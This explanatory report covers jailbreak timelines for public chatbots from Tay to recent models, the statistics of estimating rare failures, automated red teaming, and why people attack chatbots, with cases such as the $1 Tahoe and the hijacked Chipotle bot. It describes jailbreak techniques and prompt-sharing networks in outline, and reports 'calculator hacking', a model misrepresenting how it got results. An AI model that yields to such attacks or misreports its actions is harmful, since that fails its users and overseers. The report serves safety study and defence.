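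|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 23 March 2016 | Same day, about six hours after a 4chan thread opened | Command that made it post any text | Exploring Possibility Space | Yes. Other users repeated it |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Same day | Jailbreaks that reframed a forbidden request | Users' posts | Yes. Other users repeated them |
| Bing Chat, 7 February 2023 | 1 day after the announcement | Prompt injection that revealed hidden instructions | Posts by Liu and von Hagen | Yes. Microsoft confirmed the instructions |
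| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | About 4 hours | Jailbreak: weapons, drugs, medical advice | apurvns.pages.dev | Not known, though Pliny posted the method |
| gpt-oss, 5 August 2025 | 1 day | Jailbreak: drugs, weapons, malware | Dataconomy | Not known |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Found within 24 hours, in the press by day 4 | Jailbreak: a petrol bomb | Çelebi | Not known |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Date unclear; 5 minutes of work | Jailbreak: dangerous instructions | The Technology Express | Not known |
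| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 5 days; 30 minutes of work | Jailbreak: chemical and biological weapons | Intelligibberish | Not known |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by May 2026 | Already public before launch | Jailbreak for the previous model | Struppek and colleagues | Not known |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | About 1 day | Jailbreak: several subjects | SecurityWeek | In part. Anthropic accepted some answers as genuine but denied a jailbreak |
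| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | No widely reported claim known | – | – | – |

Galactica is missing because its visitors mostly needed no exploit.

The last column gets worse over time, partly because of what the exploits do. Anyone could check Tay's repeat function or a ChatGPT jailbreak by trying it, and a failed attempt did no harm. But a responsible finder who has obtained instructions for a nerve agent will not publish the method, and without it nobody else can repeat the test, so the most alarming claims are often the hardest to check.

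### Why the reported times are probably too short

Journalists report successful jailbreaks as early as the first day but don't cover failed attempts. Models that resist attack may therefore be missing from the record, and the time recorded for any other model is that of the first person to break it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The lack of a well-known claim against Astra is only weak evidence that its safeguards held, because somebody may have broken it and kept quiet or reported the flaw privately.

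People who find exploits have reasons to exaggerate. Android Authority reported that Aim Intelligence, which said it broke Gemini 3 Pro in five minutes, believes models are improving too fast for safety measures to keep up. A quick and complete break would support that view. Gizbot's *Gemini 3 Pro Raises Safety Questions* pointed out that the firm did not publish its prompts or full results, so readers had only its word for the time taken and for what the model produced.

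People who repeat these reports then leave out the doubts. The blog post about GPT-4o says Pliny extracted "nuclear weapon plans", but a chatbot's answer about nuclear weapons is likely to be far less useful than that phrase suggests. Schneier (2026), a more careful writer, also left out a doubt. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, he wrote on his security blog that people had bypassed Fable 5's restriction on cyberattacks within days, but did not mention that Anthropic disputed this. One of his readers objected that Pliny seemed to have needed many tricks and unusual experience, and that the vast majority of users could not do the same.

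Security companies also use new models to advertise. Hall's post about the 11 jailbreaks promotes 0DIN's scanning product and invites readers to request a trial. Hall attributes the government's action against Fable 5 to Pliny's viral post, although Anthropic traces it to the Amazon report. He credits Anthropic with steady improvement, which makes his post more believable than a simple sales pitch, but he does not give the size of the catalogue or say what each jailbreak unlocked.

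Press reports of a "jailbreak" soon after launch can describe failures that differ greatly in harm. NeuralTrust got GPT-5 to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers jailbreak GPT-5 with multi-turn Echo Chamber storytelling* (2025) describes how the firm steered the model toward the answer over several turns of a story. This was a real failure of the safeguards, but people have made Molotov cocktails for generations without a chatbot. Aim Intelligence claimed to have obtained instructions for sarin and smallpox from Opus 4.6. If that claim is accurate and the instructions would work, it is a far more serious failure.

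### Calendar time and expert effort

The time between a system's release and the announcement of a jailbreak is a poor guide to how hard the system is to break. Aim Intelligence announced its jailbreak of Opus 4.6 five days after the release, but said the jailbreak took 30 minutes. Most of the difference has nothing to do with the safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models and safeguards, often before launch, measures how much effort experts need to break a model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's work, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. UK AISI's experts needed about 10 minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that the second model required about 40 times as much effort. It adds that in both tests the experts looked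 for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas.

Two models are a small sample, and Davies called time a "pretty rough metric". The two figures also measure different kinds of work. For the first model, the expert found and applied an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing it. For the second model, the experts had to develop a new attack, which explains part of the fortyfold difference. Needing a new attack is still an improvement, because far fewer people can invent an attack than can copy one, and UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

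But seven hours is only one working day, so an expert who starts on the morning of a launch could break the better-defended model by the evening. Both models would then have been broken on the first day, and the news headlines could be the same despite a fortyfold improvement in the safeguards.

### Strong in the system card, embarrassed online

Safeguards within a single model also vary by type of harm. Davies described a model that took UK AISI about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The developer had put its effort into a narrow set of dangerous requests. A system card that concentrates on biology can therefore accurately report strong safeguards on the same day that someone posts a genuine screenshot of the model's vile remarks about a celebrity.

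This unevenness is partly deliberate. A developer can build a classifier for one kind of request and leave the others to the model's own refusals, as Anthropic emphasised in its reply to Pliny. Some subjects are also easier to defend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that a developer loses less by blocking a subject with few legitimate uses. Insults are harder to block because novelists and historians need them. Coverage can be incomplete even within one category, and AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

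A screenshot of a successful jailbreak on launch day can be consistent with the system card, which usually reports a rate. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreak attempts in the OpenAI test mentioned earlier, so about one in twelve got past its refusals, though other safeguards might have stopped some of those.

UK AISI and the testing firm Gray Swan compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to human attackers in a public competition. More capable models did slightly better, but capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes most of the improvement in robustness to developers' targeted spending on classifiers and on training against attacks. This would also explain why UK AISI's experts needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak one company's recent model for biological misuse and about five hours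 for another's.

### Has the time lengthened?

The time from launch to the first public claim of an exploit has not clearly lengthened. It was less than a day for Tay and ChatGPT, and about a day for Fable 5, ten years after Tay. Astra may be an exception, but a lack of headlines is not enough to establish that.

Getting a model to comply with the most dangerous requests now takes more effort, at least when its developer has invested in preventing it. UK AISI's comparison is the best evidence for biological misuse. In cybersecurity the evidence comes mostly from developers, including the Fable 5 bounty that found no universal jailbreak in about 1,000 hours. 0DIN's figures also support this. Of the jailbreaks in its catalogue, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last count is a minimum, because the suspension cut 0DIN's testing short. The counts also cover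 only known jailbreaks, which are the easiest for a developer to prepare for. OpenAI, for example, retests its models against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. A falling count shows that developers are fixing old flaws, but it is weaker evidence about new ones.

For most other harms, 10 minutes may still be enough, and an attack that is already public can work on a less protected model. Progress has been slowest for models that anyone can download, such as gpt-oss. Their users can cheaply remove the training to refuse and switch off any separate monitoring, and the developer cannot repair copies already downloaded. According to the summary of Davies's talk, such models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

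The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models, even if they add only a few hours of expert work, can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. This gives governments and others time to prepare. The institute does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. In December 2025, Davies said his team had jailbroken every model it had tested, and he expected attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improved.

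## Why does a small team miss what a large public finds?

A large public finds failures that a small team misses partly because it makes more attempts, so rare failures are more likely to turn up. The simplest version of this probability argument treats all attempts as alike, but real attackers differ in skill, learn from refusals and copy one another.

### The basic calculation

Suppose that every hostile attempt has the same probability p of succeeding and that no attempt affects any other. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

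1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering a particular failure. A team that makes 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once. If hostile users no more skilled than the team make 100,000 attempts on launch day, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

In practice a developer doesn't know p, only that its testers made n attempts and none succeeded. The largest p still reasonably compatible with this result is the one that gives n failed attempts in a row a 5% chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound on p the rule of three.

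| Attempts | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 failure | Upper bound on p if none succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 3 in 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.99% | 3 in 1,000,000 |

A test of 10,000 attempts with no successes is thus still consistent with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30 successes among the 100,000 attempts on launch day. The true number may well be zero, but the test can't establish that. The same rule applies to larger tests, such as the Fable 5 bug bounty, in which about 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a million more like them could still produce 30.

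### Differences in skill

Assuming that everyone has an equal chance of success overstates the testing team's chances. Suppose instead that one person in 1,000 knows a trick that works once in 100 attempts, and that nobody else can succeed. The average success rate is still 1 in 100,000. Ten testers drawn from the same population make 1,000 attempts each. A tester who knows the trick will almost certainly succeed, but there is only about a 1% chance that any of the ten knows it. The team's chance of success is therefore about 1%, rather than the 10% the simple formula gave.

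The same change hardly affects the public's chance of success. If 10,000 people make ten attempts each, about ten of them will know the trick, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 62%, almost the same as before. The team made 10,000 attempts but had only ten people who might know the trick, compared with the public's 10,000.

Developers choose their testers, and a tester who already knows the trick has a 95% chance of showing that it works within about 300 attempts. One good recruit can therefore be worth more than many extra hours of testing, but it is hard to know whom to recruit when nobody has yet seen the trick. Contest results suggest that skill is this uneven. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) reports that about a third of the players in one contest solved every challenge, while many solved very little.

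A system's weaknesses are uneven too. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the chance of success vary from one forbidden request to another, so that some requests succeed almost at once and others only after many attempts. In their model, the share of requests that have not succeeded after N attempts each shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α, where α depends on the attack, the target and the set of requests. If α is 0.4 and half of the requests succeed within 100 attempts each, about 80% would succeed within 1,000. If every request were equally hard, practically all of them would succeed within 1,000 attempts.

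Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate after 1,000. Their predictions were off by about 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that only made random changes to the text of a request succeeded less often than a more sophisticated attack on the first try, but more often by the fifteenth. A developer that tries each attack once may therefore focus on one that is less successful over many attempts.

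Even the same request can get different answers, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small downloadable models, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they took only the answer made up of its most probable words. When they repeated each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. A company might notice one customer making the same forbidden request 10,000 times, but would find it harder to notice 10,000 customers making it once each.

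### Learning and copying

Attackers also learn from their attempts, so the attempts are not independent. Someone who guesses blindly at a number between 1 and 100,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance each time. If they are told after each guess whether it was too high or too low, they can find the number in at most 17 guesses. A refusal from a chatbot is a much vaguer hint, but it can show an attacker which approaches are worth pursuing.

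Testers learn in the same way, often from better feedback, so learning doesn't automatically favour the public. A crowd may not improve over time, either. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which successes rose roughly in line with attempts, and about 3% of attempts succeeded overall. Individuals may have improved while new arrivals and unfamiliar tasks held the average down.

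Copying has a larger effect. In the worked example, 100,000 attempts produce one success on average. If the successful user posts the method and half of the 2,000 people who try it succeed, that adds 1,000 successes. The upper bound of 30 no longer applies, because it holds only if everyone searches separately. If a tester had found the method before launch, there might have been no successes, so which side finds an exploit first can matter far more than how many times either side would have found it alone.

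Attackers may also use methods that worked on other models, as happened with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The evidence on how often attacks carry over is mixed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) tried attacks designed for one model on others and found that many worked, which creates a risk that different companies' systems fail together. *APort Vault* (2026), which tested whether AI agents would make payments they were not allowed to make, found that attacks carried over much less often. At three of the test's levels, it replayed 2,809 attacks against 14 models. Only 83 beat any model, 43 of those beat just one, and none beat more than five.

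Part of the disagreement may arise because *APort Vault* replayed attacks exactly as people had written them, whereas a person can adapt a method to a new target. Dziemian and colleagues warn that their contestants adapted attacks in this way, which may make the attacks look more transferable than they are. Even if attacks transfer poorly between models, this gives little protection against copying on launch day, because people who copy a new jailbreak usually try it on the model its inventor posted it for.

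### Variety against volume

More attempts help only if they sometimes reach something new. Software testers measure this with a method borrowed from ecologists, who need to estimate how many species they have missed. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) credits Marcel Böhme with observing that testing is also a search for unseen species. In this analogy, each kind of behaviour a program can show is a species, and each test input is an animal caught in a net.

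The standard estimate of the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new kind of failure is named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of attempts. If 10,000 attempts have produced 20 kinds of failure exactly once each, the chance is about 1 in 500. Many kinds seen only once suggest that plenty remain to be found, while a team that keeps rediscovering the same few has nearly exhausted what its methods can find.

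*STADS* (2018) applies this idea to fuzzing, in which a program bombards software with automatically generated inputs. After about 100 hours of one such run, the estimated chance that the next input would reveal anything new was about 2 in 100 million. Such an estimate is a much better reason to stop testing than a feeling that there is little left to find, but it describes only the process that produced the inputs. An estimate based on a red team of English-speaking security engineers can show that such engineers are running out of ideas, but it reveals almost nothing about what teenagers, novelists or fraudsters will try.

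### Forecasting from the worst requests in a small sample

A developer can also use a small test to forecast failures that it hasn't seen. A request can fail in a test and still have a small chance of working. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure that chance for each request and call it the elicitation probability. If a tester sends each request once, one that works once in 500 tries and one that works once in a billion will probably both look harmless, but the first is a much stronger warning.

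The method then uses only the ten highest probabilities in the sample. In a sample of 1,000 requests, the highest is roughly the probability for a one-in-1,000 request, and the tenth highest is the probability for a one-in-100 request. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare the requests are. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as record floods, gives reason to expect the points to lie near a straight line. They extend the line to one request in 100,000 to forecast how dangerous the worst request is likely to be in a launch that receives 100,000 requests.

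To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 requests aimed at each. They made forecasts from small samples and checked them against larger ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts of the worst request's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes and models, 72% were. Forecasts that are too low make a model look safer than it is. This happened 34% of the time with their method, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

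A factor of ten is still a wide margin. If a developer forecasts a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and receives 100,000 requests on launch day, it should expect ten failures if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, but has only about a 10% chance of seeing even one if the true rate is 1 in a million. The average miss was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so a minority of forecasts must have been off by much more than a factor of ten. A line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which requests happen to be in the sample.

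Most of the measurements also used a stand-in for harm, such as the probability that the model would write one particular sentence. This is quick to compute, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller experiment that counted actual answers containing a key term, the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the cases in which some request would work more than half the time.

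The most serious limitation is that Jones and colleagues drew the small and large samples from the same source, so the larger one contained more requests but no new kinds of request. Their simulated attackers also did not adapt to refusals. The method can therefore help extrapolate from 10,000 attempts to 100,000, but not when the extra 90,000 come from people with different ideas. The researchers tested it on increases of up to a thousandfold, but real services can receive billions of requests a day.

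Angell and colleagues have since reduced the number of answers needed to measure rare failures. They alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that often produces harmful answers. They then weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's. This method can estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000 from only 500 answers. The developer still has to know which request to test, and Angell and colleagues found that even an innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten.

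### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI tries to make its test requests resemble real use by taking them from past conversations. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this method, called deployment simulation. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details and deletes the last answer. The new model writes a replacement. An automated grader checks the replacements for known kinds of bad behaviour, and OpenAI uses the frequency of each kind as its forecast for the new model. After release, OpenAI can check the forecast by running the same grader on real conversations with that model.

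OpenAI used this method for GPT-5.6 Sol, replaying users' conversations with GPT-5.5. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company expected about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns to break its harassment policy. It also expected forbidden sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and bad answers about mental health to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%.

OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, compared the results with what the model had actually done, and reported a median error of about 1.2 times. This shows that the replay is fairly realistic, but not that the forecasts for GPT-5.6 came true.

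Williams, Sheahan and colleagues properly checked forecasts for earlier models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21 and concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. The method predicted the direction of large changes well, but overall it did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. It did better than that assumption mainly where the rate changed by half or more.

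This approach is poorly suited to rare attacks. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Suppose one message in 100 is a hostile attempt and one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. A successful attack then occurs once in 10 million messages. Replaying a million messages has about a 10% chance of including one, which is no better than the small team's chance at the start.

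Replaying more conversations would help find rare failures, but it would not show how attackers respond to a new system, because the recorded users were writing to the old model. If someone tried a jailbreak on GPT-5.5, was refused and gave up, the replay shows whether GPT-5.6 refuses the same message, but not what that person would have typed next if the new model had refused less firmly or answered half of the question. Replays also contain none of the attacks that people will invent once they discover the new model's habits, and few that exploit tools the old model lacked. For example, conversations with a chatbot that could not read the web would have revealed little about how Bing Chat would react to finding a user's posts about it.

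The sample may also miss some careful attackers, who are among the users who matter most. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, customers who connect their own software to the model, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. These exclusions are sensible, partly for privacy, but a careful attacker has obvious reasons to be in one of those groups.

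Some evidence, however, suggests that ordinary users change slowly from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues found that most of their largest errors came from flaws in the replay rather than from changes in what users wrote. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. In early experiments, simulating several turns instead of one didn't noticeably improve the forecasts either. But hostile users are a small part of the traffic, and they could all suddenly change tactics with little effect on these averages. OpenAI presents the method as an addition to red teaming.

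### Do automated red teams change the arithmetic?

Automated attackers can make as many attempts as a developer is willing to pay for. A million independent attempts would almost certainly find a 1-in-100,000 failure, and OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. If only the number of attempts mattered, developers could now match a launch-day crowd before launch.

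A program can make many attempts and still miss the trick in the earlier example if it tries too few ideas. Suppose that one idea in 1,000 works, and that a working idea succeeds only once in 100 attempts. A program that tries ten ideas 100,000 times each makes a million attempts, but its chance of success is about 1%, the same as that of the ten testers. A program that tries 1,000 ideas 300 times each makes only 300,000 attempts and has a chance of about 61%.

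Some automated attackers come to repeat a narrow range of attacks. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attacks and so encourages similar ones. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which introduced one such method, reports that its attacker tended to settle on a few ways of framing a request. The model trained against this attacker still struggled with a well-known style of jailbreak that the attacker's usual framings didn't include.

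Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the effect in three training runs. The attacker wrote several attacks on each of 26 targets, and a program measured how much those attacks differed in meaning and wording. By the end, this variety had fallen by 37–39%, and attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical had grown from 14% of successes early in training to 63%. A developer watching only the success rate would have seen steady improvement, as the share of targets that the attacker beat at the first try rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

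Variety fell by 28–32% when Tava compared attacks of similar length, though in two of the runs it rose at first. The experiment used two fairly small models and single messages, and Tava chose when to stop after seeing interim results. It also had no comparison run with a different reward, so it can't show that rewarding only success caused the loss.

Some automated attackers vary their methods widely. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) had language models try to break into the same deliberately weak computer system 100 times each. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of its runs, while GPT-4o-mini fully succeeded in 56% but took 98 different paths. A less successful but more varied attacker may be the better choice for finding as many weaknesses as possible. Developers can also increase variety by rewarding an attacker for trying something new,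 or by running several attackers that tend to use different methods. *Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests rewarding new strategies, because methods that only varied the wording did not help.

Of the 15 professional red teamers whom *Organization Matters* interviewed, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on those available. But few of them used research on real users to decide which harms to look for, so human teams can have narrow ideas too.

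Automated search also makes the rule of three harder to apply. A good automated attacker concentrates on a system's weakest points, so its success rate isn't the rate at which the public will succeed. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, point out that such a search can show where and how a model fails without showing how likely the failure is.

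Eshra and colleagues instead approach a rare failure in stages. They generate random prompts by a fixed method, keep those that produce the worst behaviour, search similar prompts for worse behaviour, and repeat. They can calculate the probability of the behaviour they reach from the number of stages. If each stage keeps one prompt in ten, for example, five stages reach behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 prompts. They obtained estimates with as few as 200 prompts. But so far they have measured only excessively long and repetitive answers, and their random prompts look little like anything a person would write. They therefore offer the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, and warn against reading them as forecasts of what real users will encounter.

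## Who attacks public chatbots, and why?

How many people attack a chatbot, and what they try, depends on what they hope to gain. Most hostile users who have publicly explained their motives were curious, bored, annoyed or looking for an audience. Criminals and armed groups also use jailbreaks, but they have good reasons to keep this secret.

### Curiosity and play

*Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) reports interviews with 28 people who attacked language models, held in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The researchers first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaks, then asked each to suggest others. The participants included professors, software engineers, students, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. A few worked on professional red teams. The interviews lasted almost an hour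 on average, and the researchers asked participants to attack a model live and explain what they were doing.

Most participants attacked models in their own time because they enjoyed it. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one of them said. Another would start by wondering what a model might do and spend an hour or two on it. Some played games with a fixed goal, such as getting a model to give a recipe for methamphetamine or suggest cannibalism, and one participant set these challenges for friends and family.

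Many participants also worried about the harm models could do. One wanted the public to see that Sam Altman did not have OpenAI's models under control, and that "when faced with a clever opponent, these things will break down immediately". Others hoped for a job in the field or liked the attention they got online.

Inie and colleagues sorted the participants' methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, a summary from Derczynski's employer, NVIDIA, groups them into five families: language, rhetoric, possible worlds, fiction and stratagems. Few of the amateurs worked from a plan, and one compared the activity to "hacking at something with a machete". Most participants outside the professional teams spent 15 minutes to an afternoon on each attack, or up to a day if they meant to write about it.

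Attacking a chatbot also takes much less technical knowledge than attacking most other software, because the attacker writes in ordinary language. Inie and colleagues cite an experiment with 92 people in which users without special training jailbroke models, although those who rated their knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to do better.

The interviews are good evidence that these motives exist, but they can't show how common each one is. The researchers looked for people who shared their attacks openly, and they acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. They later defined the activity they studied as non-malicious, so their finding that participants meant no harm reveals little about hostile users in general.

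### How methods spread

One participant thought that at most a dozen people were active in the whole scene on Twitter, but it grew quickly. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that 803 user accounts had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. About 79% of those accounts shared only one prompt, but 28 accounts kept working on theirs for more than 100 days.

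Shen and colleagues also identified 131 families of similarly worded prompts, which they call "communities". About nine in ten were small. A typical small family involved two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the 11 largest involved 24 accounts on average and lasted 208 days. The researchers suggest that people copied and adapted the prompts that worked, and that the rest soon disappeared.

New prompts usually appeared first on the forum Reddit or on Discord, a chat service with many private groups. They reached prompt-collection websites an average of 23 days later. By the autumn of 2023, however, those websites had become the main place to share prompts. Some Discord users slowed the spread by asking others to keep a prompt off public sites, where developers might notice it. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit.

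Users of JailbreakChat, one of the sites that collected jailbreak prompts, voted on whether each prompt worked. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), the site ran from early 2023 to 2024 and listed the prompts with the most net votes first. A newcomer could try the top prompts without understanding why they worked.

More recent measurements suggest that Discord is still a major source of jailbreaks, but that most shared prompts fail. *PrompTrend* (2025) traced 42.9% of newly seen jailbreaks to Discord. Attacks from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for the code-sharing site GitHub. Even so, if each prompt has an independent 2.8% chance of working, someone who tries 50 of them has about a 76% chance that at least one will work. The real figure is probably lower, because many prompts are variations on the same idea.

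### What a screenshot is worth

In December 2023, Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealership, when a chat window opened, labeled "powered by ChatGPT". According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), White wanted to see how general the chatbot was, so he asked it to write a computer program, and it did. He posted screenshots on Mastodon, and within hours somebody had copied them to X.

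Other people then tried it themselves. One of them, Chris Bakke, got the chatbot to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1. His post drew more than 20 million views, according to Colombia One. The dealership did not honour the agreement.

Fullpath, which made the chatbot, looked through the chatbot's logs. In *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, Fullpath's chief executive, Horwitz (2023), counted 3,000 attempts to make the chatbot say silly things and wrote that 99% of them had failed. Fullpath had earlier claimed, in a statement published in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership's AI Chatbot*, that it had stopped every attempt to hack the chat. The two accounts are compatible only if "hack" meant something more serious, such as stealing the dealership's data, which nobody seems to have managed. Business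 Insider read some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot had often refused.

If 99% of the attempts failed, about 30 succeeded. People shared some of those successes, and one of the posts reached millions.

Horwitz also wrote that real shoppers don't behave like this. A reader of The Autopian who had managed call centres for ten years replied that pranks were absolutely normal. White, who set off the attack, was himself a real shopper, since he was thinking of buying a car when he asked his question.

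The next case, a month later, also began with a real customer. Ashley Beauchamp, a London musician, was trying to find a missing parcel using the delivery company DPD's chatbot, which could not connect him to a person. He asked it for a joke and a poem about how bad the company was, then got it to swear. In Zeus News' *DPD customer service chatbot swears and calls company 'worst delivery firm'*, he explains that he was so frustrated by the chatbot's limits that he tried to find out what it could do. His post about the exchange had a million views within 24 hours. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*, quotes him as saying that he was no closer to finding his parcel but had had "an entertaining 10 minutes".

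These cases show why an embarrassing screenshot is an attractive goal. Making one takes minutes and no special skill, and anyone can see that a delivery company's chatbot shouldn't call the company the worst in the world. A jailbreak for biological weapons is a much worse way to get attention, because it can take far longer to find and most readers can't judge the result.

A screenshot of a chatbot's mistake draws more attention when the company is famous. Several hundred dealers used Fullpath's chatbots, but the jokes were about Chevrolet. The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1* reports that General Motors, which owns the brand, contacted the publication unprompted to point out that individual dealers had signed up for another company's tool. The same answer from an unknown garage's chatbot would probably have amused far fewer people.

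Fame can also affect how soon an attack comes. Fullpath had been offering these chatbots for about six months before White's question brought a crowd. A chatbot may therefore seem safe for months because nobody with an audience has tried to break it.

Screenshots can also mislead. Bakke wrote that he had bought a Tahoe, but he had only a chatbot's agreement. The Autopian tested chatbots at other dealerships about a day later and could not reproduce the strange answers, but Fullpath seemed to have tightened its restrictions by then.

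Some pranks may express a dislike of the technology itself. By mid-2025 the restaurant chain Taco Bell was using AI to take orders at more than 500 drive-throughs, and a prank order for 18,000 cups of water spread online. United Nations University's *When AI Takes Your Order* calls this deliberate sabotage and describes customers as resistant to dealing with AI. The customer could equally have placed the order to make a funny video.

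### Reputation and politics

Some people want a lasting reputation, which takes more than one popular post. The best-known example is Pliny the Liberator, who announced early jailbreaks of GPT-4o, gpt-oss and Claude Fable 5. Because Pliny is a pseudonym, the reputation rests on what its owner has done in public, and each major launch is a chance to add to it. The first person to announce a jailbreak gets most of the credit, so speed matters. Pliny's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 brought press coverage and a public reply from Anthropic. Pliny may also object to restrictions on AI, as the name and the boast of having "liberated" a model suggest.

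Academic and independent researchers also need public credit for their work. AI Frontiers notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's bug bounties for chemical and biological jailbreaks require participants to keep their findings secret, in Anthropic's case even after the jailbreak is fixed. Many jailbreakers publish on X instead. Prize money alone won't attract people who mainly want recognition.

Political trolls are harder to identify. The 4chan users who attacked Tay met on a board for political discussion and got the chatbot to post racist slogans, but they also plainly enjoyed themselves. A racist tweet under Microsoft's name would please both a committed extremist and a bored teenager, so we cannot tell from the tweet alone which of them was responsible.

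### People who want what the model produces

Other hostile users mainly want the answer itself rather than an audience. In March 2026 people discovered that Pepper, a chatbot that takes orders for the restaurant chain Chipotle, would also answer programming questions. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) describes a post about it by Nishant Hooda, the head of Docket. Docket sells tools for testing customer-service AI, so Hooda had a commercial reason to publicise the fault.

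Maksim Soltan found a way for other software to use Pepper, and Rob Dezendorf built it into a free programming assistant called ChipotlAI Max. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, the project began as a joke, and Dezendorf hoped that Chipotle might offer him a marketing partnership. He also thought the assistant had become popular because programmers could not afford the AI tools they wanted. Chipotle soon blocked it, but other programmers had already copied the code dozens of times, and Dezendorf's project page encouraged people to use other companies' chatbots the same way. Chipotle faced minor embarrassment and a larger risk, as CX Foundation points out, of paying for strangers' computing.

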